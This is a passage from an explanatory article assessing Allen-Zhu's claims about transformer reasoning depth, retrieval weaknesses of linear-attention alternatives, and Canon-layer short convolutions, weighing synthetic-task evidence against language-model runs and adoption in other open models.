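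The central claim, about reasoning depth, remains untested in language. Even at 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, no model reliably beat guessing on the two-step birth-year question. The largest transformers reached about 50 percent with no other text, but lost most of that advantage when 500 tokens of other text were included. Allen-Zhu therefore trusts the synthetic tasks more than the language runs, and argues that a model large enough for two steps would probably still fail at three. This makes the depth prediction hard to refute, because a failure to see it in language counts against the language test instead of the prediction. Current models often write out their reasoning, which turns one eight-step question into eight one-step questions. For them, accurate single lookups may matter more than the depth that Depo measures.

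Among these results, the retrieval gap has the most independent support. MiniMax's purely linear models failed to find planted facts, and Gonon and colleagues and Zuhri and colleagues both found that many alternatives to attention retrieve poorly. MiniMax also reported multi-hop deficits that appeared only at scale, which fits the Depo ranking, but the company gave no scores.

The controlled evidence for Canon layers at scale comes from Allen-Zhu's own work. Primer, a transformer design from 2021, had already applied a short convolution to queries, keys and values. Two later open models, Inkling (975 billion parameters) and Marin (535 billion), also include short convolutions, some of them in positions similar to those Allen-Zhu recommends. This suggests that both teams found short convolutions worthwhile, but adoption alone doesn't show how the same models would perform if trained without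 them.
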